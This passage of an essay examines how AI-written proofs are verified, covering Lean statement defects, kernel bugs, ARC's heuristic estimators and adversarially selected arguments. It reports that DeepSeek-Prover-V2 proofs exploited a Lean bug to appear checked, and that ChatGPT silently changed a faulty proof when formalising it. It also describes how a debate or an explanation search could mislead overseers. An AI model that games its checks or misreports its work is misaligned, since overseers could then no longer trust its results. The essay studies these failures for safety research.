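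A single nontrivial zero off the critical line would have been a short refutation of this kind for the Riemann hypothesis. A proof has to cover infinitely many zeros, so someone has to check an argument. This proof was correct, so it shows only that Lean can accept a correct argument of this size. The evidence about how Lean handles incorrect ones comes from mistakes and from attempts to cheat.

### Statements that don't mean what they should

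Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended statement, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because it makes the statement false, so nobody can prove it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI systems. One problem included the condition that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. Zero is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so the condition could never hold. Since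 anything follows from an impossible condition, a prover could "solve" the problem in one step without doing any mathematics.

Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement that looks right on paper. Every operation has to return something, so 2 ÷ 0 is 0, and with natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. The audit's automatic checkers flagged 4,833 possible defects across about 10,000 problems, including 398 that came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. These counts aren't error rates, because some of the collections are versions of one another and many of the flags are only warnings. But the defects got into widely used collections, and they could raise or lower the scores that researchers reported for AI provers.

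A correct Lean theorem may also not be the main result of the paper it accompanies. About 290 of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and according to Xena, around 38 of those files don't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 rather than the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

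People can catch a wrong statement by reading it. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and Mathlib's definitions are well tested. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification in 2026. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

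According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. This is a good argument, but it covers only some mistakes. If the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, it would still be true with an extra entry or a definition that is too broad.

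Long definitions are the one place where something like an obfuscated argument could survive in Lean, since one bad line among thousands can spoil the result without the kernel detecting it. But 5,600 lines take only a few weeks to read, and an expert can test a definition by proving familiar facts from it, such as the number of elements in a group. The problem will grow if AI systems write libraries faster than people can read the definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcomed a large formalisation effort but warned that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

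### Added axioms and broken kernels

If an author adds a convenient axiom, the kernel accepts proofs that rely on it. Lean also treats "sorry", its placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom. The command that lists a proof's axioms shows both. Some authors have good reasons to assume a known result that nobody has formalised yet, but Rute (2025) told other Lean users that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust."

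The Lean Language Reference advises people to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, runs the kernel on the export, and checks whether the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

The kernel can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains how both failed. In one unusual kind of definition, the kernel skipped part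 of an expression, so an author could put something nonsensical there and derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. Nanoda checked that part, but an unrelated bug let this expression through. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He objected that Lean's kernel does too much, and said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. This supports using independent checkers, though the mistakes turned up in a deliberate search and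 not in a proof that someone was trying to pass off as real.

Other software around the kernel can mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in how Lean handles pieces of text to make the editor show its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof. Lean's developers have also fixed this bug.

Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory are. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is partly circular, and the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same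 checking method. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share a bug. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so the extra safety takes little time.

It is less clear whether AI systems look for such bugs without being asked. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an agent do so, only publicity stunts made to look that way. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an older bug that let a search command report success when the kernel hadn't checked a proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on this bug. Both reports can be true, because a model rewarded whenever Lean reports success can learn to exploit a loophole during training without planning to cheat.

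Kernel bugs are serious, but they have little to do with obfuscation, because they don't depend on length and people can find them once they suspect one. Three days after the Collatz "disproof" appeared, Kiran Gopinathan had cut it down to a short proof of a plain contradiction.

### The abc dispute

Before AI wrote long proofs, mathematicians already disagreed about at least one. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, claiming to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, their sum c, and the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. This product is usually larger than c, but for 1 + 8 = 9 it is only 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture says that for any exponent greater than 1, even 1.0001, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

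Few people could follow the papers, which rest on a large theory that Mochizuki developed himself. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in Kyoto and then reported a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating things he keeps distinct as identical. A journal he edits published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists still don't accept the proof.

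Scholze and Stix could say exactly which step they thought was wrong, which no critic can do in an obfuscated argument. The two sides disagree about whether that step is valid, and such a dispute could arise over either a long correct argument or a long wrong one. To an outsider, the dispute still looks much like an obfuscated argument, because one expert says the proof is complete, others say it isn't, and hardly anybody can tell who is right.

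A project to formalise Mochizuki's theory in Lean is now under way. If it produces a proof of abc that the kernel accepts, the conjecture is settled, and its statement is simple enough that nobody could reasonably argue about what it means. If the project stalls, it will settle less, because the kernel can reject a particular proof but can't show that no better version exists. Mochizuki could say that the formalisers had misunderstood him, and his critics could say that nobody can fill the gap. Even so, the formalisers would have to spell out what Corollary 3.12 uses from earlier results, which fourteen years of discussion have not achieved.

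### Knowing that a proof is correct and knowing why

Someone might also prove the abc conjecture in Lean by a different route. That would settle the conjecture but not the dispute over Mochizuki's papers, because Lean would have checked only the new proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that a Lean proof can be valid even when the informal proof it was translated from is wrong. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, although the polynomial is 1 there. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. Anyone who treated the Lean proof as a check of the original would have wrongly concluded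 that the original was correct.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls a solution using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean. Lean therefore hasn't checked the paper's version of those steps. They don't say that the paper is wrong, and one extra derivative may well make no difference to the result. They also prove that, in general, translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real translations go wrong.

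For the Riemann hypothesis, there was no paper to compare. Rubinstein has been writing one with the help of several AI systems, and his draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims in ordinary mathematical language, none of which it proves outright. So mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a full explanation in their own terms.

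A proof that has passed the kernel can still be hard to understand. This hardly matters for obfuscation, where the danger is that a false conclusion will be accepted, and the theorem can still be used in other formal proofs. Understanding the proof matters more to a mathematician who wants to adapt its method to a new problem, because they have to know how the method works.

### Software

Computer programs are the obvious next use for proof checkers, because they are already written in a formal language. In the past, this took too much labor to be practical. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, worked correctly took about 20 person-years. AI models can now do much of this work.

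A proof about software can be narrower than it sounds. Suppose someone proves that a program running in a single thread can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover longer inputs or several threads running at once, and it doesn't show that the program returns the right answer. It is still a strong guarantee, because it covers every input up to the size limit, while testing could only try some of them.

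People can easily overstate what such proofs establish. The Ethereum Foundation looked at a claim that developers had verified the "correctness" of certain instructions in SP1, a system for proving that a program ran as it should. It pointed out that they had shown soundness, meaning that wrong results don't pass, which doesn't guarantee that right results always do.

Somebody also has to say what the program should do, which is easy for some tasks. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* project, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proof and proved the translations faithful. Nobody had to decide what "correct" meant for each translation, because the original statement served as the standard. The models did 97% of the work on their own.

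Python is a harder case because it has no precise written definition. In practice, it means whatever CPython, the program that runs most Python code, does. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied parts of CPython into Lean and proved theorems about the copies. The agents wrote 613,318 lines and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. Because there was no definition to prove the copies against, the agents compared them with CPython on tens of thousands of inputs. Lean's kernel guarantees the theorems about the copies, but only these tests and a second agent's review support the claim that the copies match CPython.

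### Why "this model is safe" is different

A neural network is a program whose behaviour is as well defined as CPython's. Someone could state in Lean that a given model never produces a particular password in response to any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, so the proof couldn't check them one at a time and would have to use facts about how the network works. Such a proof may be too hard to find, but everyone would agree on what the theorem meant.

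"This model is safe" is harder to state formally than "this program has no memory errors". A memory error happens inside the computer, and one can define it by saying which parts of memory a program may touch, but harm happens outside the computer. The same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, and the same change to a file can be a repair or an act of sabotage. A formal statement of safety would need definitions of the people involved, what they want and what would happen next, and no library like Mathlib supplies them. Researchers don't agree on an informal definition either. Some would count a model as safe if it isn't scheming, while others would also want it to resist misuse.

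One could still pick a definition and prove that a model meets it. All the difficulty would then be in getting the definition right, which the kernel cannot check. A definition could leave out an important kind of harm, much as a benchmark problem can leave out a condition, but the omission would be harder to notice than in mathematics, where a mathematician can usually recognise the missing condition by reading the problem.

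The same goes for the premises of a safety argument. Lean would accept the developer's calculation in the example of the ten papers, because the arithmetic is right. The theorem would state the assumption that the studies were independent as an explicit hypothesis, but somebody would still have to notice that it was false.

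## The view that an algorithm should judge explanations of neural networks

Lean can express the claim that a model never produces a certain password, but any proof of it may be about as long as a check of every prompt. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has been looking for a kind of explanation that is easier to find than a proof and that a computer can evaluate without anyone needing to understand it. ARC counts an explanation as short if it is about as large as the network, which for a large language model means billions of numbers.

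*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) compared this idea with two existing approaches. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, usually aims for explanations that people can follow, but a network may not work in a way that allows this. Formal verification requires certainty, which may be unrealistic even for simple properties of small models. ARC's explanations would not have to be certain or possible for people to follow.

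One use would be to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If a model does something terrible once in a billion prompts, testers need about a billion samples to see it, but an explanation of how the model works might show how likely it is. Another use would be to notice when a model does well for the wrong reason. Suppose a financial assistant scores well in training because it invests sensibly, but later scores well because it launders money, which the scoring system misses. ARC would find an explanation of the good scores in training, then use only that explanation to predict the later score. Because the explanation covers investing but not money laundering, the predicted score would be low, and the mismatch would alert the developer.

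### The presumption of independence

ARC calls these explanations heuristic arguments. They use ordinary deduction, but also let people presume that two quantities are independent until someone shows a reason to link them. For example, if two events have known probabilities and no known connection, we presume that the probability of both happening is the product of their probabilities. Anyone who later finds a connection can revise the conclusion.

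The main example in the 2022 paper is twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. About one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is very hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If the two events were independent, the probability would be about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Near 10,000, where ln N is about 9.2, this gives each number roughly a 1 in 85 chance of starting a pair, or about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are actually four.

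A miss of that size can easily happen by chance. An overlooked connection is more serious, because even a probability of 1 in a heuristic argument accounts only for chance. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes are one apart. This is wrong, because one number in each such pair is even and 2 is the only even prime. For twin primes, the known connections have a smaller effect. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, while other possible divisors mostly lower it. Together, these connections raise the estimate by about 30%.

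Heuristic arguments have a good record in number theory, with some striking failures. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. A heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies found one. For a³ + b³ = c³ the simple argument also predicts solutions, but there are none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, and there are no small ones to start from. Christiano and colleagues sampled at random from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the problems. They warned against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they couldn't tell how often equally convincing arguments can be made for false claims.

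### A best guess from a set of arguments

A formal definition needs a counterpart to Lean's kernel. The 2022 paper proposes a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It doesn't search for arguments itself. It takes a set because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, doesn't settle a question. If Alice gives a reason to think a number is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to combine them.

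Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator to have the following properties, as well as returning the right answer for a plain constant.

- **Linearity.** The estimate for X + Y is the estimate for X plus the estimate for Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** If one of the arguments proves that X is at least zero, the estimate for X is at least zero, whatever the other arguments are.
- **Indifference to irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has no bearing on X doesn't change the estimate for X. Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
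- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument links X and Y, the estimate for X × Y is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all of these properties. Some are easy to get alone. For example, an estimator that returns the midpoint of the best proved lower and upper bounds respects proofs. But suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each at ½, so its estimates add up to 2.

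To make the problem manageable, they suggested studying circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and asking how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. The crudest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. For a small circuit in the paper, it gives 30/64, or about 47%, instead of the correct 25%, because two of the gates share an input. A heuristic argument can supply this missing information as advice about which connections to track.

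Their best estimator for a related kind of circuit takes such advice and assumes that every connection the advice leaves out is zero. This can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the estimator sets the covariance of X and Z to zero, its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6, or −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Neyman later found an algorithm for logic circuits that does satisfy linearity and respect for proofs, described in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). It collects every linear constraint that the arguments prove and finds estimates that fit them all, but irrelevant arguments can change its estimates.

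### Valid arguments that mislead

Unlike Lean, even an estimator with all these properties could be misled by a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to expect either, so the estimate for A + B + C is 0. If someone proves that A is +1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true total is −1, so the valid proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues think that this would happen to an ideal reasoner too, and that anyone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some.

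The effect grows with the number of terms. If a sum has 50 terms equal to +1 and 50 equal to −1, the estimate before any arguments is 0, which is correct. An adversary who has worked out all 100 terms then submits proofs for only the 50 that are +1. Respect for proofs fixes the estimate for each of those terms at 1, the estimates for the others stay at 0, and by linearity the estimate for the sum becomes 50. Every proof is valid, so someone who checks them all will find nothing wrong.

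A person would probably ask how the adversary chose the 50 terms. The kind of estimator that ARC wants can't take this into account because it is deductive, meaning that it changes an estimate only by what an argument directly implies. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this from an inductive estimator, which also treats known cases as evidence about unknown ones. If an inductive estimator treated the 50 proved terms as a random sample, its estimate would be 100, which is even worse, so it would need information about how the adversary chose them.

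Someone could instead check terms at random, and checking ten of the 100 would probably be enough to raise suspicion. But random checks are poor at detecting very rare failures, which is one of the main reasons for wanting heuristic arguments. Christiano and colleagues also value deductive estimators because these might explain why a network behaves as it does, which a sample of its behavior does not.

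### From bad estimates to estimates that never settle

An appendix to the 2022 paper covers increasingly severe versions of the problem. With a finite sum, the error is limited because the terms eventually run out, but it can still be large. A million random terms of +1 or −1 typically add up to within a thousand or two of zero, but proofs of only the positive ones would push the estimate to about 500,000. The estimate becomes reliable only once the estimator has seen a large share of the terms.

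Let each f(x) be +1 or −1 at random, and consider the infinite sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The total is almost certainly finite, and typically about 2 away from zero, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. An adversary can bring the estimate to 100 with roughly 150,000 correct calculations, and a critic can bring it back down with negative terms. Because the terms never run out, either of them can always move the estimate as far as they like by going further along the sum.

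The appendix shows that the two sides may not cancel out even if they take turns, as in debate. Suppose each f(x) is instead 2 with probability one third and −1 with probability two thirds, so that the average is still zero. A simplified version has 300 equally weighted terms, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the true total is 0. Alice shows a 2 on each of her turns and Bob shows a −1 on each of his. Each of Bob's arguments moves the estimate only half as far as each of Alice's, so after 100 turns each, she has added 200, he has subtracted 100, and the estimate is 100. Bob needs another 100 turns to correct it. In the infinite sum he never catches up, and the estimate grows without limit although the true total is finite.

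Proving that the answer lies within fixed limits doesn't solve the problem either. In the last example, the answer must lie between −1 and 1. It is the highest level that the running total of the first infinite sum keeps returning to or approaching in the long run, with totals below −1 counted as −1 and totals above 1 counted as 1. If the estimator has seen terms that add up to −100, the remaining terms are very unlikely to bring the total back above −1, so the estimate is close to −1. An adversary can then show enough positive terms to bring the known total above 100, which moves the estimate close to 1. The adversary can keep reversing the estimate this way forever, and with a suitable change to the example, a debate would swing back and forth too.

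The appendix offers no remedy that works for every quantity. A reasoner who knew how the arguments were chosen could correct for the selection. For example, if an adversary has picked the argument that raises the estimate most, the adversary found no stronger one, which is evidence that the true value isn't much higher. But this correction requires a model of whoever chose the arguments, and an estimator given only the arguments has no such model. Christiano and colleagues conclude that one should be careful with arguments from untrusted sources, and that the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead.

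They also discuss whether every misleading argument has a short answer. Suppose an argument makes a true statement look very unlikely. They think it plausible that, with a good enough estimator, some reply would always make the statement believable again, and that this reply wouldn't need to be much longer than the statement and the misleading argument combined. They doubt that allowing for the misleading argument's length fully deals with adversarial selection. Even if such a reply always exists, a critic still has to find it.

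### An argument that nothing can overturn

Christiano and colleagues' main hope is that only badly behaved quantities allow this kind of manipulation. They state the hope as an open problem, which is Equation 1 in the 2022 paper. Let X be a quantity for which people already have a convincing informal argument that its value is about μ. The estimator, written Ẽ, should satisfy

∃π such that ∀{π₁, …, πₙ} containing π: Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ.

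The informal argument should have a formal version π that keeps the estimate near μ, whatever other arguments an adversary adds. This avoids having to define what makes an argument misleading. Christiano and colleagues consider only cases where a large revision of the estimate would astonish experts, and they treat any argument that causes such a revision as probably spurious.

In one of their examples, they ask whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard program that scrambles data into 256 bits, produces an output of all zeros. If the outputs behave like coin tosses, each input has a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, and there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the probability that at least one works is about 63%. An adversary who calculates one output and shows that it isn't zero lowers the estimate by only about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues thought that even a shift of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development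 in cryptography. So selecting valid calculations doesn't help the adversary here unless it can do an astronomical number of them.

In the 100-term sum, an argument that works out every term would satisfy the equation, because once every term is proved, nothing an adversary adds can change the answer. If the argument is only that the terms look like coin tosses, the answer is right until the adversary adds its 50 proofs. When a quantity has too many terms to list, π has to describe some structure that determines the answer.

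An estimator could pass any fixed list of examples by storing the answers, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large private set for testing. They thought that if a subtler kind of selection worked on ordinary quantities, their goal would be impossible and the whole project in doubt. It is also unclear how far success in number theory would carry over to neural networks. Mathematicians have a fairly good sense of which estimates about primes no further discovery would change, but hardly anyone could name such an estimate about a language model.

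### Errors that an estimator can't predict

Neyman's algorithm shows that linearity and respect for proofs aren't enough to make an estimator reasonable. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further property, starting from the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, someone who expects to raise an estimate after hearing more evidence should raise it now.

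For example, take the sixth digit after the decimal point of each of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120, and add up the twenty digits. With no arguments, the natural guess is 20 × 4.5, or 90. A proof that the first digit in the sum is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty bring it to the true total, 78. Now suppose that the estimator has only the first proof and has to estimate what its own estimate will be once it has the second as well. The answer should be 90.5. In general, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, the paper asks that

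G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where G(Y | Π) is the estimate for Y given the arguments in Π. Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation. A companion property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator also be unable to predict its error about Y from its estimate of any other quantity.

Both properties caused problems because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by recognising this type of question and returning its current estimate, which would be no evidence of how well it reasons. Even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains the estimator's own code, so the properties give little guidance on what the estimator should do with simple inputs.

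The paper then considers a version called accuracy, which avoids this self-reference by measuring the estimator's errors over many similar problems. The errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with each of a chosen set of simpler estimates. If they were correlated with a simpler estimate, adding a multiple of that estimate would improve the result.

This version makes it hard to combine arguments. One test problem is to find the average product of several random quantities that follow a joint bell-curve distribution. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways to pair off the quantities. There are three ways for four quantities and more than 650 million for twenty. Each argument adds up the terms for some of the pairings. The obvious way to combine two arguments is a weighted sum, but the right weights depend on how many pairings the two share. Christiano and colleagues proved that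 counting the shared pairings is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method. They found a way to approximate the weights, but it can be extremely slow when the arguments overlap heavily. They conjecture that no efficient method gives an exactly accurate combination.

Their other test problem is the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all such choices. The row totals, the column totals and the grand total each give a quick estimate, and a weighted sum combines these accurately. But for a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight zeros, this sum is negative, although the permanent is 0 and can't be negative for any grid without negative entries. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing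 by the grand-total estimate avoids negative answers when it is defined, but it isn't accurate in the required sense. The choice of problems to average over is also arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore gave up on accuracy, and had no other version of the principle that satisfied them.

Iterated estimation wouldn't have prevented adversarial selection even if it had worked, because the property applies to any fixed set of arguments, regardless of how someone chose them. In the 100-term example, an estimator with no arguments can correctly predict that its future estimate will be 0, because it hasn't yet received the 50 proofs. Once it receives them, its estimate moves to 50. Christiano and colleagues list selected arguments as a separate challenge. They ask what an estimator should do with an argument that computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. It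 might just add up the positive terms, or it might be responsible for detecting the selection.

If the estimator just adds up the adversary's 50 separate proofs, Christiano and colleagues would like another way to mark the argument as poor. One candidate is Hilton's surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for every computation it contains. It would penalize the 50 proofs more heavily than a short argument that explained the whole pattern. Christiano and colleagues say this wouldn't stop an estimator from being fooled, but could help people search for better arguments to give it.

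By the time the paper came out, ARC had mostly turned to an approach that treats a heuristic argument as a statistical model of the activity inside a network. It has also posed narrower questions about whether such explanations exist and how well they must perform, such as the no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle.

### Selected arguments and obfuscated ones

The first of the five conditions holds because the conclusion is wrong, with an estimate of 50 for a sum of 0. The second doesn't hold, because no step in the argument is flawed. The third holds, since random checks of the steps can't find a flaw, though not because of the argument's size. In the case of A + B + C, a single proof is enough to mislead.

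The two problems differ most on the fourth condition. In the 2020 debates, the honest debater knew that something was wrong but couldn't find it, whereas a critic of a selected proof can see exactly what is missing. The adversary had to work out which terms were positive, and an equally able critic can work out which are negative. When she still loses, as in the debate over terms of 2 and −1, she has too few turns to present enough of what she knows. More turns would solve this if the sum is finite, but a debater facing an obfuscated argument could use them all on steps that turn out to be correct.

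The fifth condition holds for the kind of estimator ARC has in mind, because the estimator has no information about how the arguments were chosen. A human judge could ask, but would learn little if the argument were billions of numbers found by a training process, which is how ARC hopes to get its explanations. In the example of the financial assistant, the developer would search for arguments that make good scores in training look expected, perhaps by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains the network. Even if nobody intended to mislead anyone, this search could favour arguments that make good scores look expected everywhere, including when the assistant launders money, and there would be no warning.

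A heuristic argument could also be obfuscated in a sense closer to the original. Suppose an explanation of a network treats two quantities as independent when they are strongly linked, and neither its author nor any critic can find the link. The estimate would be wrong because of one bad presumption among perhaps billions. Christiano and colleagues discuss a related case from cryptography, in which someone scrambles a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can work out its structure. If the circuit always outputs 1, running it on random inputs would still give strong evidence that it nearly always does, but anyone writing an efficient proof would have to unscramble it first.

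Christiano co-wrote both of these papers and the 2020 post on obfuscated arguments. Neither paper mentions obfuscated arguments in its discussion of adversarial selection, though one considers debate as a remedy and shows that it can fail.

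## How often errors in AI-written proofs and papers go unnoticed

The 50 selected proofs and the ten papers with a shared assumption are invented examples. Evidence about real AI work has to come from mistakes AI systems have made and what it took to find them. Suppose a reviewer misses a flaw because she has ten minutes to read a long proof. The flaw may only be tedious to find, in which case more time or more reviewers would probably expose it. But if she is as able as the author, knows the conclusion is false and still can't find the mistake after weeks of looking, the argument may well be obfuscated in Barnes and Christiano's sense. An error rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to know whether anyone could point to the error once they looked properly.

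### Two convincing proofs

No proof assistant checks informal proofs, but experts can usually agree in the end on whether a step holds. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five small conjectures from their own field, which studies how to choose the best set of items when the items overlap in value. (A tablet is worth less to someone who already owns a computer.) They picked problems they thought a strong student could solve within a day. They gave GPT-5 a short description of each problem and one or two relevant papers, but no hints.

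It produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five. In one of these it proved a different bound than Feldman and Karbasi expected, and when they checked the proof, they found that their conjecture was false. The proofs for the other two problems were wrong, but they looked plausible and even convincing until they were examined in detail.

The fourth problem was to prove that an algorithm's result is at least a certain fraction of the best possible. Partway through, GPT-5 had a lower bound containing a factor it correctly described as at most 1, and it dropped the factor. This is like showing that a number is at least 0.8 × 10 and concluding that it is at least 10. Elsewhere, GPT-5 used a standard tool that works for one class of functions but not for the broader class in the problem. It also added a remark to defend a doubtful inequality, but argued for a slightly different one.

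The main mistake in the fifth proof is easiest to see in a special case. Suppose a charity assigns ten volunteers to ten jobs under two rules: each volunteer gets at most one job, and each job gets at most one volunteer. The algorithm adds one pairing at a time, and the proof tracks how many pairings from the best possible assignment are still available. Giving the cooking to Ann can rule out two of them: the one that gives Ann a different job and the one that gives the cooking to somebody else. GPT-5's proof removes both but counts them as one. After three rounds it assumes that seven of the ten pairings are left, when there may be only four. The paper GPT-5 was adapting had only one such rule, so counting one lost item per round was correct there.

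Both mistakes are easy to see once someone has pointed them out, and a reader who works through a small case by hand would probably notice the second. But the proofs run to several pages of inequalities, most of which look like the ones in the attached papers, and a reader has to check each one to find those that fail. GPT-5 wrote each proof in less than twelve minutes. Feldman and Karbasi limited the study to five conjectures and one model because checking the proofs was so laborious.

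One of their smaller complaints about the fifth proof seems to be wrong. They say the algorithm may run out of items before it finishes, because a set of the size it needs may not exist. But in each round, GPT-5's version finds a set of pairings that would complete the assignment to its full size, and adds one pairing from that set. The remaining pairings would still complete the assignment in the next round, so the algorithm can't run out. The proof still fails because of the miscounting, but the mistaken complaint suggests that a judge shouldn't treat an expert's report of an error as conclusive, even when the expert has read the whole argument carefully.

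These proofs aren't obfuscated arguments. Feldman and Karbasi found the flaws, and the conclusions may not even be false, since both researchers think some interesting guarantee for the fifth problem may be provable. But they know this field very well and were probably more able than GPT-5, so their success doesn't show that a second copy of GPT-5 would have found the same mistakes.

The success rate is also out of date, because models have since proved far harder theorems. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the core idea of a proof that refutes a recent conjecture relevant to cryptography. Jin verified the argument and reorganised it for clarity. Cases like this show that people can check some advanced AI-written arguments, but they don't help to estimate how often errors go unnoticed, because mathematicians mostly publish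 the AI proofs they managed to verify and rarely report the ones they gave up on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger sample, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They reported solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) says the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) says each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

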